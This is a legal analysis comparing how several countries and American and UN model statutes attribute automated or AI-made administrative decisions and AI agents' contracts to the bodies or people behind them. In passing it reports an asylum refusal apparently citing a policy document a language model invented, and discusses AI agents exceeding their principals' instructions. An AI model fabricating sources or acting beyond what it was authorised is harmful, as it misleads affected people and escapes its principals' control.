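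In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal held unanimously that section 103 makes proof of an officer's involvement unnecessary. Lady Justice Asplin supported this reading by noting that Parliament would have had no reason to exempt people who had already won if HMRC still had to prove an officer's role. The penalties survived this challenge, although the Upper Tribunal had sent the case back for a new panel to consider whether Marano's early payment justified reducing them.

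### The question the court left open

The Court of Appeal added that it was not deciding whether section 103 allows "a fully automated process in which there is no human involvement". It accepted Marano's notice although nobody at HMRC had looked at the file before the notice went out. The question it left open concerns a process in which no human took part even at an earlier stage, for example by choosing the criteria.

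Asplin wrote that a public body can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers. Both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and she stated that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Her result did not depend on these remarks, so a later court could depart from them.

Suppose HMRC staff trained a model on old cases and let it pick which taxpayers to penalise and by how much. There was some human involvement, because people chose the model and switched it on, but no one chose the criteria. The tribunal in *Rogers and Shaw* had been satisfied because people chose the criteria. The penalty is valid under the bare test from *Marano* if HMRC sent it, but it may not be under Asplin's remark about artificial intelligence.

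A taxpayer would struggle even to raise the issue. HMRC concedes that a human must be involved, but it does not have to prove that one was, and the taxpayer cannot see inside the system. The requirement could therefore remain in theory but almost never affect a case. A tribunal could fix this by ordering HMRC to explain its process once a taxpayer gives a concrete reason for doubt, but neither of the higher rulings in *Marano* required this.

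HMRC must still prove that it sent the notice. In *Gerrit Wals v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal cancelled penalties on returns that had arrived between 108 and 638 days after the normal dates, because HMRC had not established that it had served notices to file. The returns themselves were weak evidence of service, as Ross Martin's *No late filing penalties for voluntary tax returns* explains, because Wals might have filed them voluntarily.

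### Deeming rules in Austria, Australia and Britain

Parliament could instead have made a senior official the author of HMRC's notices. Austrian tax law does this. Under section 96 of the Federal Tax Code (JUSLINE, *§ 96 BAO*), a written decision normally bears the signature of the person who approved it. Austria's Administrative Court concludes from this that a decision takes effect only if it can be traced to an official's approval, and so to that official's will.

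A further rule, now in the section's second paragraph, covers notices produced by computer. In a December 2010 ruling, reproduced on JUSLINE, the court read it as an irrebuttable presumption of approval. According to JUSLINE's fuller copy of the ruling, the presumed approval is that of the head of the tax office named on the notice. Even proof that the head knew nothing about the notice would not rebut the presumption. The court saw no constitutional problem, at least for the add-on charge before it, and noted that computers make mass procedures faster and cheaper (also on JUSLINE).

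Austria also settled the outsourcing question that troubled the British judges in *Marano*. For years a federal computing office produced and posted the notices. According to JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 1996/7/10 92/15/0157* (1996), the court held that they remained the tax office's own, because they named the tax office and went out under its responsibility. But a 2018 amendment removed the presumption for the rulings of administrative courts, according to another decision on JUSLINE, so a judge must actually approve a ruling.

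Section 495A of the Australian Migration Act attributes the computer's act directly to the Minister. The section, as quoted in Levingston's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014), lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, exercise powers or do related things "under the Minister's control". The Minister is then "taken to have" done whatever the program did under that arrangement. There is no presumption that the Minister approved anything. The section dates from 2001, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales. In 2012 the government relied on it for SkillSelect, a system that invites skilled migrants to apply for visas (Parliament of Australia, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012).

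Levingston, who writes about Australian immigration law, gives the example of a woman of 31 who had got her previous working holiday visa before she turned 30. The online form blocked her from completing a new application. In his view the age limit mattered to whether she should get the visa, not to whether she could apply, so the form had taken away a right that the statute gave her. The deeming rule makes that refusal the Minister's own act, since it covers anything "related to making a decision", but it does not make the refusal lawful. If Levingston is right, a court could make the department accept her application, and the department could not defend itself by blaming the website.

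Other Australian statutes attribute the decision to someone less senior. Under section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, the author is the "responsible person" for the arrangement, who can be the chief executive of Medicare, the public health insurer.

Section 2 of the British *Social Security Act 1998* contains the clause that Thomas found missing from the tax statutes. It provides that a decision belonging to the Secretary of State may be made by an officer acting under his authority or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". A contractor's computer may also make the decision if the contractor could have made it itself. Because the statute openly allows a computer to make a minister's decision, it needs no legal fiction. It requires a human to be responsible for how the computer runs, but nobody has to be told who that human is.

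The differences matter when something goes wrong with the system. In Austria the presumption stops any argument that no one approved the notice. An Australian applicant can at least argue that the program was not under the Minister's control, or fell outside the arrangement, so that the clause never applied. A British benefit claimant can argue that no officer was responsible for the computer. These arguments will rarely succeed, since the department has all the evidence, but the wording allows a court to examine them. A department could also hardly use such a clause to disown a letter in the way the Australian tax office disowned its letter to Mr Pintarich, because the clause does not depend on what any officer was thinking.

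### What a taxpayer loses with the officer

The officer's role is easy to overrate. In *Rogers and Shaw* no one at HMRC had considered either man, and a name at the bottom of the notice would not have changed that. Pintarich's letter carried the name of a Deputy Commissioner who had nothing to do with its contents. Where statute fixes the amount, as with the £100 penalty, an officer has little to add. Someone who plainly received a notice and ignored it should not escape the penalty because HMRC can't find out who approved a program seven years ago.

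Institutional authorship also means that a taxpayer knows where to send an appeal without knowing who holds which post, because the department remains when staff retire or change jobs. The department also has more difficulty blaming a mistake on a junior employee or a contractor.

But the officer requirement was useful because it led HMRC to describe its criteria, its scan and its 200-case sample in court, to prove that officers were in charge. Under section 103 HMRC can answer the same challenge with a copy of the notice and a record of posting, so anyone who wants to know how the system picks people has to find out another way. This may be the largest loss, and it is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect whether a particular penalty is correct.

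There is also less chance that someone will stop a penalty that makes no sense. An officer who had to form an opinion about Marano's £574,422 penalty might have asked why he should pay it on tax he had handed over years earlier, or might have signed it without looking. Requiring an officer gives the taxpayer a chance of human judgment but doesn't guarantee it, and that chance matters much more in a case like Marano's than for a £100 fine.

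In *iDecide*, a 2019 Federal Court of Australia speech, Justice Perry warned that citizens and their advisers may not know that automated systems were involved in decisions that affect them. A deeming rule adds to the problem when the letter carries a minister's title. A notice in the department's own name is less misleading, but it is no more informative about the machine's role.

### Spain names the bodies, Italy keeps the person

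Most of these losses concern information, and a legislature can require that information without making a decision's validity depend on an officer. Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 comes close to doing this. It defines an automated act as one that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee's direct intervention. Before using such a system, the authority must establish which body or bodies are competent for its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also indicate which body counts as responsible when someone challenges the result.

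In *Marano* no one could tell the Upper Tribunal who had chosen the criteria or whose computers had run the program. Under a rule like Article 41, HMRC would have had to assign those responsibilities before the first notice went out, and a taxpayer with a complaint would know which unit to ask. Suppose a Spanish town fines drivers automatically for entering a low-emission zone. The town might make its traffic department responsible for the specifications, its IT office for the programming and the mayor for challenges. A driver whose electric car the system mistakes for a diesel could then contest the fine with the mayor without first working out which office made the mistake.

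One weakness of the article is that it requires the authority to designate bodies rather than people, so an "IT office" may turn out to be two employees and a contract with a software company. Another is that it does not itself specify what happens to a fine if the authority skipped this step, so much depends on how the courts treat the omission. Spain deals separately with the seals and codes that prove where such an act came from. Even so, complying would probably cause an honest authority little difficulty, since it has to divide up these jobs anyway.

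Italy took the opposite approach to AI. Under Article 14 of Law 132/2025, public authorities may use AI only to support their decisions. A person must stay free to decide, and that person is solely responsible for the decision and for the procedure that led to it. This is closer to *Khan Properties* than to section 103. An Italian authority could not defend an AI-drafted refusal by arguing that the institution had sent it and no person had to take responsibility for it.

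This works well if the person has time, knowledge and freedom to disagree. It can work badly for an official who has 80 AI-drafted replies to send before lunch. He is responsible for all of them on paper, but his manager set the quota and someone in the ministry chose the model. "Solely" is probably there to exclude the machine, but read literally it also excludes the manager and the ministry, who may have had more influence over the outcome than he did. Spain's list would at least identify them. The two rules don't conflict, so a legislature could require both a human who can refuse and a record of who built and supervises the system.

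For rule-based systems with fixed amounts, the Spanish solution seems better than attributing the decision to an officer nobody has to consult or a department that doesn't have to explain itself. Italy's insistence on a person is easier to defend for decisions that call for judgment, provided the person can actually do the job.

Section 103 has neither safeguard and also lacks the conditions in the other statutes. The Australian Minister must keep the program under control, and a British benefits officer must be responsible for the computer's operation, whereas a British tax notice needs only to come from HMRC. If an HMRC program began sending notices that nobody there intended or could explain, the wording of the section would still make them HMRC's notices. Under Austria's general procedure law, unlike its tax code, whether the result is the authority's act depends on whether the authority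 controls the process.

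## How much control makes an automated decision the authority's own

A statute can treat an authority as the author of a decision it has no power over. Suppose a small town hires a software company to fine drivers who enter its old centre. The company sets the criteria, runs the program and posts the letters on the town's letterhead, and the contract doesn't let the town change the criteria or hold back a letter. If the institution's name is enough to make it the author, these are the town's fines. But a driver who asks the town why she was fined will reach officials who don't know and can't stop next week's letters.

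Austrian constitutional law requires the authority named on a computer-made decision to have determining influence (*bestimmender Einfluss*) over the process that produces it. The Constitutional Court developed this requirement in the 1980s, when programs followed rules that people had written. In autumn 2026 Austria's parliament put it into a general law on automated decisions that also covers learned models.

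### The Austrian rulings

In 1980 the Constitutional Court accepted two ways of tracing a computer-made decision to the will of the responsible authority, according to the government's explanatory notes to the bill (Österreichisches Parlament, *Erläuterungen*). An official could read and approve the printout, or the authority could approve the program in advance, provided that the program left the staff at the computer nothing to decide. Staff could still enter information the program asked for, as long as they had no choice about what to enter.

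In 1987 the court upheld rules that let authorities issue computer-made decisions without a signature or a recognisable approving official. It held that the constitution does not require a decision to originate in a particular person's mental process, which is nearly the opposite of the majority's view in *Pintarich*. However, it also held that another body must not produce and issue decisions in an authority's name when the authority did not cause them. The authority that answers for a decision must be able to exert determining influence over the automated process. The court was concerned with legal protection, since a person who challenges a decision challenges the authority named on it.

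The Administrative Court added in 2006 that a contractor may enter the data and run the program on the authority's behalf. The town in the example could therefore hire its software company, but the contract would have to let the town control what the program does.

The 1987 ruling requires only the ability to control the process, so an authority that could correct its program but never does may still meet this requirement. The authority does not have to control each result separately. The 1980 ruling helps explain why control of the process was enough. If a program applies fixed rules and its operators have no choices to make, whoever controls the program also controls every decision it produces. With a learned model, an authority can control the process and still not know what the next decision will be.

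### What section 18a permits

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) previously required a human official to approve every written decision, even when a machine produced thousands of them. Tax offices work under their own code, which contains a presumption of approval. On 23 September 2026, the lower house voted to change the AVG's requirement, with the three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, in favour and FPÖ and the Greens against (Cornelißen 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The upper house approved the law on 8 October (APA-OTS 2026, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*).

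The details below come from the government's bill of June 2026, Österreichisches Parlament's *Regierungsvorlage*. Parliament's account of the September vote, APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), mentions the same label on automated decisions and the same periods for objection and withdrawal. Under the bill, the new rules take effect at the end of the day the federal law gazette publishes them. Even then, an authority must take further steps before it can use an automated system.

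Full automation under Austria's new section 18a first requires a regulation listing the kinds of matter in which it is allowed. The highest authority in the field issues this regulation, for example a federal minister or, for a town's own affairs, the municipal council. Where that authority has not covered a matter, the deciding authority may issue a regulation itself. A specific statute can also permit or exclude automation directly. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works objects that parliament should have made this choice, which is instead spread over a very large number of bodies, since Austria has about 2,092 municipalities.

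Under the bill, the matter must suit full automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of the art. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The bill excludes decisions in appeals and similar proceedings, and for fines it covers only simplified penalty orders. It sets extra conditions for health data and other especially sensitive information. But it does not rule out asylum or social assistance, so people in those fields depend for protection on a minister's judgement of what is suitable.

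The bill does not rule out discretion either. The government argues that an authority can sometimes decide in advance how it will use its discretion. For example, a town that awards heating grants might decide to give 200 euros to every household below a certain income and have a program apply this rule. This seems reasonable as long as the rule suits the cases that come in, but a family whose income fell sharply last month may need someone to make an exception.

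In the listed matters, nobody has to approve the individual decision. The letter must carry the authority's name and electronic official signature, the date, and a notice that the decision is fully automated. The notes also describe a summary in simple language with each decision, but the bill does not require one.

The authority must also publish on its website which matters it automates, together with the information that EU data protection law requires about the system's logic and consequences. It may automate only cases that begin after this notice appears. People who check the website can then find out beforehand that a machine may decide their case.

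### Traceability, testing, intervention and checks

Section 18a permits a fully automated decision only if technical and organisational measures secure the authority's determining influence. The bill requires at least four such measures, and the Österreichisches Parlament notes describe what the government expects of each.

The authority must be able to trace how the system works in sufficient detail. This is fairly simple for a rule-based system, because a given input leads to a given output and an official can approve the rules. For a learned model, the authority should know enough to make a well-founded forecast of the results, as far as current methods of explanation allow. That includes knowing what data the model was trained on.

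A competent authority must test the system before use and document the test. The authority that tests the system need not be the one that will use it, so one Austrian state could rely on another's test. The government considers testing especially important for machine-learning models, whose results may depend on factors unrelated to the legal conditions. A model trained on old grant files might, for example, treat certain postcodes as a reason for refusal.

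The authority must be able to intervene. It should be able to keep a case out of the automated process, or stop the process at any point while this is still technically possible. Its officials must also keep checking samples of the results, and how many they check depends on the kind of case.

The government adds that a system should generally not keep changing by itself how it reaches results. If the law or case law changes, the authority needs to adapt the system, have an official approve it again and run a new test. It also needs a separate legal basis to develop the model further with data from people whose cases the machine decided. These conditions are sensible, but several appear only in the notes, which a court may consult but which, unlike the statute, do not bind it.

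### Two weeks to object, two months to withdraw

A person who receives a fully automated decision has two weeks to object in writing and need not give a reason. The objection cancels the decision retroactively, even if it was correct, and a human official must approve the new one, which the person can challenge in court. Penalty orders keep their own procedures, which also bring in a human if the recipient contests the fine or, for an anonymous order, does not pay it within four weeks.

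This is much more generous than an ordinary appeal. In Britain, Marano needed years of litigation to establish what HMRC had to prove about its computer. An Austrian recipient can object without knowing anything about the computer or even suspecting a mistake. But the remedy does little for people who never object. epicenter.works' *AVG-Novelle* calls two weeks too short because a language model's mistakes look plausible and people may notice them only on close reading.

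The authority, or the body above it, can cancel or change the decision on its own initiative within two months after it is issued, but only once the recipient can no longer object. If a decision goes out on 1 March, the recipient can object until 15 March, and the authority can intervene from then until 1 May. It does not have to show that the particular decision was wrong. The government compares this power to an emergency brake, for when a faulty program may have affected thousands of cases and nobody can check them all in time. The authority must spare acquired rights as far as possible, and a human must approve any replacement.

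The critics object that the citizen gets only two weeks while the authority gets two months. ÖRAK's *Stellungnahme* (2026), the bar association's opinion on an earlier draft, raised the problem of a person who has already spent a grant in good faith when the authority takes it back. The reference to acquired rights gives such a person an argument but no certainty. The earlier draft offered two versions of the power, one allowing six months for unlawful decisions and the other allowing three months even where no individual error was apparent. The period in the June bill is shorter than either, and the bill still doesn't require an error.

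The government also dropped a right to insist on a human before any decision was made. epicenter.works criticised this, arguing that mistakes are easier to prevent than to spot afterwards. In its earlier opinion, *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026), it had been less enthusiastic about the right, expecting many people to waive it for fear of a longer wait.

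The effect of a breach depends on which rule the authority broke. According to the government, a fully automated decision never comes into existence if no regulation or statute permitted it, or if it lacks the official signature. If the authority skipped the test, cannot intervene or did not publish the website notice, the decision exists but is unlawful, and it becomes final unless the recipient objects.

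Determining influence therefore matters less under the statute than in the 1987 ruling, which made it a condition for treating a decision as the authority's own. Under section 18a, a town that had lost control of its system would usually still be the author of the decisions, and each recipient would have to have hers set aside separately. The Constitutional Court might refuse to attribute a decision that the authority did not cause at all, since the statute cannot override the constitution.

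### The dispute over learned models

The critics' main objection is that the four measures do not show whether an authority has determining influence. epicenter.works describes them as ordinary management practice for any government software. An authority can document a test even if nobody has said what error rate counts as passing. Kneidinger and Lohninger feared that the law would merely ascribe influence to the authority while nobody controlled the content of the decisions. The bar association also found the requirement unclear. It asked how courts would establish fault, which bears on compensation, if the law attributes a decision only to "the authority".

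APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026) quotes the Green politician Süleyman Zorba as saying that the parliamentary committee got no answer when it asked which AI systems authorities would use and who would control them. Among the coalition speakers backing the bill, Wolfgang Gerstl said that no decision would simply be left to an AI, and Muna Duzdar said the aim was not to have AI handle cases independently, but nothing in the bill prevents either practice.

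The government accepts part of the criticism, conceding in its notes that a learned model meets the requirement less easily than a rule-based system because people often cannot predict or follow how it arrives at a result. It then reads "sufficient" traceability in a way that a learned model can satisfy, explaining that authorities could otherwise hardly use one. This argument is weak because the government starts from the conclusion that authorities should be able to use such models and adjusts the requirement to fit. If methods for explaining models are poor, an authority could meet the requirement while knowing very little about how its model arrived at a result.

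A better argument for the government is that the four measures do for a model roughly what supervision does for staff. The head of a large office cannot predict what each caseworker will decide or inspect their reasoning. The head trains them, gives instructions, samples their files and corrects mistakes, and their decisions still count as the office's own. The government draws a similar parallel when it points out that the AVG can leave the rules on AI to other laws, as it does with the rules on officials' conduct.

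The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A caseworker can say which document persuaded her, and a court can call her as a witness. She can also refuse an instruction she thinks unlawful. Her mistakes affect her own files, whereas a fault in a model can recur in every similar case in the country. Supervision of people also works partly because they know they can lose their jobs.

Sampling catches frequent mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a model decides 50,000 grant applications a year and officials check 200 at random. If it gets one in 50 wrong, they will almost certainly notice. But if it invents a fact in one case in 5,000, ten people a year receive a decision with a made-up reason, and the officials have only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of them. This supports the critics' point that samples can miss sporadic errors. The authority could do better by having software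 check every decision for facts that are not in the file.

Kneidinger and Lohninger also rely on error rates of 17 to 33 per cent for specialised legal AI. Those rates come from a 2024 study of legal research tools and are a poor guide to how current models perform on a narrow administrative task. Accuracy is also different from control. The town in the first example would have no more control over its contractor if all the contractor's fines were correct.

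Much of the disagreement is about what determining influence means. If it means that an authority can choose, test, stop and correct a system, a careful authority can have it over a learned model. The wording of the 1987 ruling points this way. But if it means that every result must follow from something the authority decided, testing cannot provide it, because a test shows how often a model is right, not that the authority decided the case. The reasoning in the 1980 ruling suggests this stricter reading. The government also adopted it in its notes, which require every decision to be ultimately traceable to the authority's will.

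So the critics seem right by the government's own standard, at least when a model makes the actual judgement. Their objection has less force when the model only prepares the facts. Suppose it reads the date and amount on an applicant's heating bill, and a written rule then calculates the grant. The authority has set the rule, and anyone can compare the model's reading with the bill. Section 18a does not distinguish between these two designs, but the government could do so in the regulations, which would meet much of the criticism. In its open letter to parliament, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), epicenter.works accepted full automation for clearly limited, low-risk mass procedures that follow rules.

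### Germany limits the decision, not the system

Section 35a of Germany's federal procedure act restricts which decisions a machine may make. A legal provision must permit the automation, and the decision must involve no discretion or margin of assessment. The section does not require the authority to test the system, intervene in it or sample its results. If the law allows only one correct outcome, the legislature has in effect already decided the case, and the authority's influence matters less.

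This works only if the machine has the right facts. The law left no choice about the baker's fine, but the scanning contractor had recorded the wrong date. An Austrian authority would have to be able to detect such an error in its continuing checks, while section 35a puts no such duty on a German one. But the German ban stops machines from deciding the questions where a learned model's lack of transparency does the most harm, such as whether a hardship is severe enough to excuse a debt.

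Section 35a does not specify the consequences of a breach, so the general rules on unlawful and void acts apply. A missing permission will rarely be obvious enough from the letter to make the act void, so the recipient may have to pay if she does not challenge it in time. Even if she does, a court might let a correct decision stand, because German law disregards some procedural errors that plainly did not affect the outcome. She has a stronger case if a machine decided a discretionary matter, because nobody weighed the options as the law required.

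The Austrian rule is stricter. An automated decision that no regulation permits does not legally exist, however accurate it is. This gives authorities a strong reason to get permission first, but it puts people who rely on a favourable decision at risk. A restaurant owner could invest in a terrace and learn a year later that the permit never existed because the town had forgotten to issue a regulation.

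Bavaria's rule is looser, because it does not require an authority to show that it controls the AI. A bill published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, adds a sentence to the state's procedure act that allows fully automatic procedures and the use of AI "subject to other provisions". How much this changes depends on how the sentence fits with Bavaria's own version of section 35a. If section 35a is one of the other provisions, the sentence mainly confirms that authorities may automate steps such as collecting documents or asking for missing papers. If the sentence counts as the permission that section 35a requires, an authority no longer needs a specific rule for each field, though the ban on automating discretion remains. The first reading seems better, because a single sentence covering every procedure would leave the requirement of specific permission with almost no purpose.

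### Approval in name only

All these rules assume that one can tell a machine's decision from a human's. This is difficult when an official approves whatever appears on the screen. She has the legal power to decide, and the file records her approval, but the outcome would have been the same without her.

In a British case from July 2026, according to epicenter.works, a judge of the Upper Tribunal found that the Home Office, the interior ministry, had refused asylum to a woman who had fled forced child marriage and severe violence. The refusal cited a country policy document that appears never to have existed. The judge thought the letter had the hallmarks of AI-generated text and that the reference was probably a hallucination, meaning that a language model had made up something plausible. The judge called this an extremely serious failing if confirmed, and so did not treat the use of AI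 as proven.

If an official approved that letter, she cannot have opened the document it relied on, because the document was invented. She may still have read the woman's account and formed her own view, and officials who write refusals themselves can also cite sources they have not read. So the citation is good evidence that nobody checked the stated reasons, but it does not prove that nobody made a decision. If the refusal had been fully automated and the Austrian labelling rule applied, the woman would at least have known from the label that no one had considered her case.

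Under the Austrian notes, a decision is fully automated if a machine generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. This is so even if an official types in the data. A machine's draft remains an ordinary human decision if an official examines its content thoroughly and then confirms it. A decision that an official approves with a click, without any examination, therefore seems to be fully automated. If no regulation covers the matter, that decision would not legally exist. A court may hesitate to go so far, because the recipient, or a neighbour or bank that relies on the decision, cannot see how carefully anyone read the draft. It could instead accept the click as approval and treat the lack of examination as a reason to set the decision aside.

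Safeguards for people affected by automated decisions can also tempt authorities to hide the automation behind nominal human approval. A fully automated decision requires a regulation, a documented test, a public notice and a label, and anybody can cancel it with a short letter. An authority can avoid all of this by having an official click "approve" on 300 drafts a day, and the recipient then has to bring a reasoned complaint in court. The German ban on automating discretion creates a similar temptation, since an authority can have a model draft discretionary decisions and an official release them.

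American tax law shows the effect more sharply. In 1998 Congress, worried that tax examiners were threatening penalties as a bargaining chip, enacted section 6751(b) of the tax code, which requires an examiner's immediate supervisor to personally approve the initial determination of a penalty in writing. The rule exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In 2019, in *Walquist*, the US Tax Court applied the exemption to a penalty for substantially understating tax, because a computer program had calculated the penalty with no examiner involved.

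If one employee determines a penalty, a second must approve it, but if no employee is involved, no approval is needed. The rule is meant to stop employees from threatening penalties to win concessions, which doesn't happen when a program applies a fixed formula. For an individual, an understatement is generally substantial if it exceeds 10 per cent of the correct tax or 5,000 dollars, whichever is more, and the usual penalty is 20 per cent of the underpayment. Someone who owed 40,000 dollars and reported 28,000 faces a penalty of 2,400 dollars, and a supervisor could do little more than repeat the calculation. Treasury regulations of 2024 restore the approval requirement if the taxpayer disputes the penalty and an employee considers the reply before the tax service assesses the penalty.

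The exemption is harder to justify if a learned model decides whether a taxpayer was negligent. Negligence depends on whether the person made a reasonable attempt to comply, and "calculated" describes that judgement poorly. If a court read the exemption broadly, the tax service could avoid the need for a supervisor's approval by removing the examiner.

An official's signature would not by itself make an automated decision the authority's own. A more useful test is whether the official could have changed the outcome and had a fair chance of noticing that she should. An official who must release 80 drafts in three hours has a little over two minutes for each, which may be enough for a fee notice but not for an asylum claim. It also matters whether she can see the whole file, whether she needs a manager's permission to disagree with a draft, and how often she does disagree. A low rate of disagreement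 is ambiguous, since the drafts may be good.

An authority can test whether its officials check drafts by adding deliberately wrong ones to the queue and counting how many the officials stop, provided that it removes the rest before they reach anyone. If the officials release most of them, the process is in effect automated, and in Austria the authority should have to meet the conditions of section 18a.

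## When an AI agent's act binds the person or firm it acts for

Under Austrian law, whether an automated decision is attributed to an authority depends on whether the authority controls the program that writes it. Private law requires much less of a manufacturer that uses an AI agent for its purchasing. If the agent orders ball bearings, the order is normally the manufacturer's own, even if the model runs on another company's computers and nobody at the factory understands it. Many firms use agents that someone else built, so if private law required real control, the seller would often have no one to hold to the order.

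The basic case is therefore easy. The trouble starts when the agent does something its principal had forbidden or never imagined.

### Software as a tool

The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, in dealings with third parties. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, the relationship begins when the principal shows that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that an AI system cannot appear in court or pay damages, and it expects courts to ask what the company or person behind the system had authorised.

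The Restatement also includes a comment that treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under that comment, a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 2012, when it held in a dispute over an online flight booking that the declaration comes from the person or firm using the computer system, not from the system.

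If a typewriter's sticking key turns 4,000 into 40,000 in a manufacturer's order, the order is still the manufacturer's, though a dealer who notices the mistake may not be able to take advantage of it. Lawyers who treat an AI agent as the same kind of tool don't have to ask what it wanted or understood. But a typewriter doesn't choose the dealer or negotiate the price. An AI agent that does these things looks more like a member of the purchasing staff, and the law has old rules for staff who exceed their authority.

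### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, in words or by implication. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's command or settings could show express authority over an AI agent, and that a user who repeatedly lets it handle a kind of task without stepping in may have authorised that task by implication. But the Restatement defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and a program has no beliefs that a court would recognise. A court could ask instead how a sensible human assistant would have read the instructions, which should work for "book a flight to Lisbon for less than 200 euros" but is much less helpful for "optimise our pricing".

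Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop forbids its sales clerk to give discounts but leaves him alone at the counter. If customers reasonably take him to have the usual powers of a clerk, an ordinary discount he gives them binds the shop. Apparent authority doesn't depend on what the agent was thinking, so it applies to software more easily than actual authority does. A firm that invites customers to settle their orders with a chatbot on its website has done roughly what the shop did.

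Apparent authority fits the traveller's case less well. An agent can't create that authority just by claiming to have it, and the airline has heard only from the agent. But the traveller gave the agent his card details, which may be enough to create it. Frankfurt Kurnit lists this among the unsettled questions about consumers' agents.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the agent paid 340 euros for the flight and the traveller boards the plane knowing this, he can hardly argue later that he never agreed to the price.

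### The American statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has enacted in some form. Under section 14, a contract can arise from the interaction of the parties' "electronic agents" even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that acts without human review, including online checkouts and AI agents. The section also applies when a human deals with such a program, and it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

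Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the drafters' comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, and the rule prevents anyone from attributing a record to a machine instead of to the person who operates or programs it. In 1999 one firm often both programmed and operated the machine. Now, when an AI agent buys a ticket, one company may have trained the model, another built the booking app and a traveller typed the request. The comment doesn't specify which of them the purchase should be attributed to, but it is most naturally the traveller's act, since he asked for the ticket.

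Part of Section 10 protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. A shopper who types 11 kettles instead of one can undo the order if the shop's system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the kettles and not have used them. The section has no matching protection for a firm whose program makes the error, so the manufacturer with 40,000 bearings has to rely on the general law of mistake.

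This may produce an odd result for consumers. If the shopper's AI agent orders the 11 kettles, she has not made an error herself, so on a literal reading she loses the protection. She could argue that a statute that treats the agent's order as her act should also treat its mistake as hers. That argument seems fair, but the drafters were thinking of a person at a keyboard.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes it, a contract does not lose its effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, and Baker McKenzie thinks this leaves courts room to decide. The Act therefore removes the objection that no human was involved but leaves everything else to state law.

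In their comment on the definition of an electronic agent, UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions. But they added that AI programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of this.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The most detailed rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators that explains each article.

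The law applies to computer systems that can act without a human reviewing each step, whether or not their behaviour is predictable. Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA. The law's drafters used "action" rather than "decision" because "decision" might imply that a system has a will of its own. This choice avoided the dispute that divided the judges in *Pintarich*.

Article 7 attributes an action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. For example, the members of a trading platform might agree that every order sent with a firm's key counts as that firm's order. Without an agreed procedure, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

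Several people could be said to "use" a system, so the guide lists factors for finding the one with the strongest link to the action. They include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits from the action and what is usual in the trade. In the Lisbon example, the app company deployed the system, but the booking is the traveller's because he chose the destination and price limit and gets the flight. If the company had bought 300 seats to resell, the purchase would be the company's. An action can be attributed to a user who doesn't know about the individual steps, and the court doesn't have to work out what the user was thinking.

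Attribution here means only linking an output to a person instead of to the machine. It doesn't prove that a message came from the manufacturer, which is a matter for signatures and seals, or decide who owes compensation. Agency law still applies, because an employee may use the system on behalf of an employer.

Article 8 softens the result, but states may leave it out. Under the article, the other party cannot rely on the machine's action if the party that used the machine could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or had reason to know, that it was unexpected. The guide's starting principle is that those who use automated systems in trade bear the risk of the output, and it presents the article as an exception for surprises that the other side could recognise. The exception covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed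 but produce something strange.

Some of the drafters thought Article 8 unnecessary, or feared that it would interfere with national rules on mistake. Their concerns were reasonable, since many legal systems already refuse to let people exploit a mistake they have noticed. But those rules often depend on what a person was thinking, and when machines act on both sides, there may be no such person. Article 8 at least lets a court consider what a party should have known.

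### Which states have adopted it

It is hard to find a state that has enacted the Model Law. A status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September shows which countries have enacted each of eleven other UNCITRAL model laws, but it has no column for this one, so it cannot confirm that no state has enacted it.

Mauritius has come close with an Act that amends its electronic transactions law to recognise contracts formed through "automated message systems" (Government Gazette of Mauritius, 26 May 2026). That term comes from an older UN convention, from 2005, so the Act may owe more to the convention than to the Model Law.

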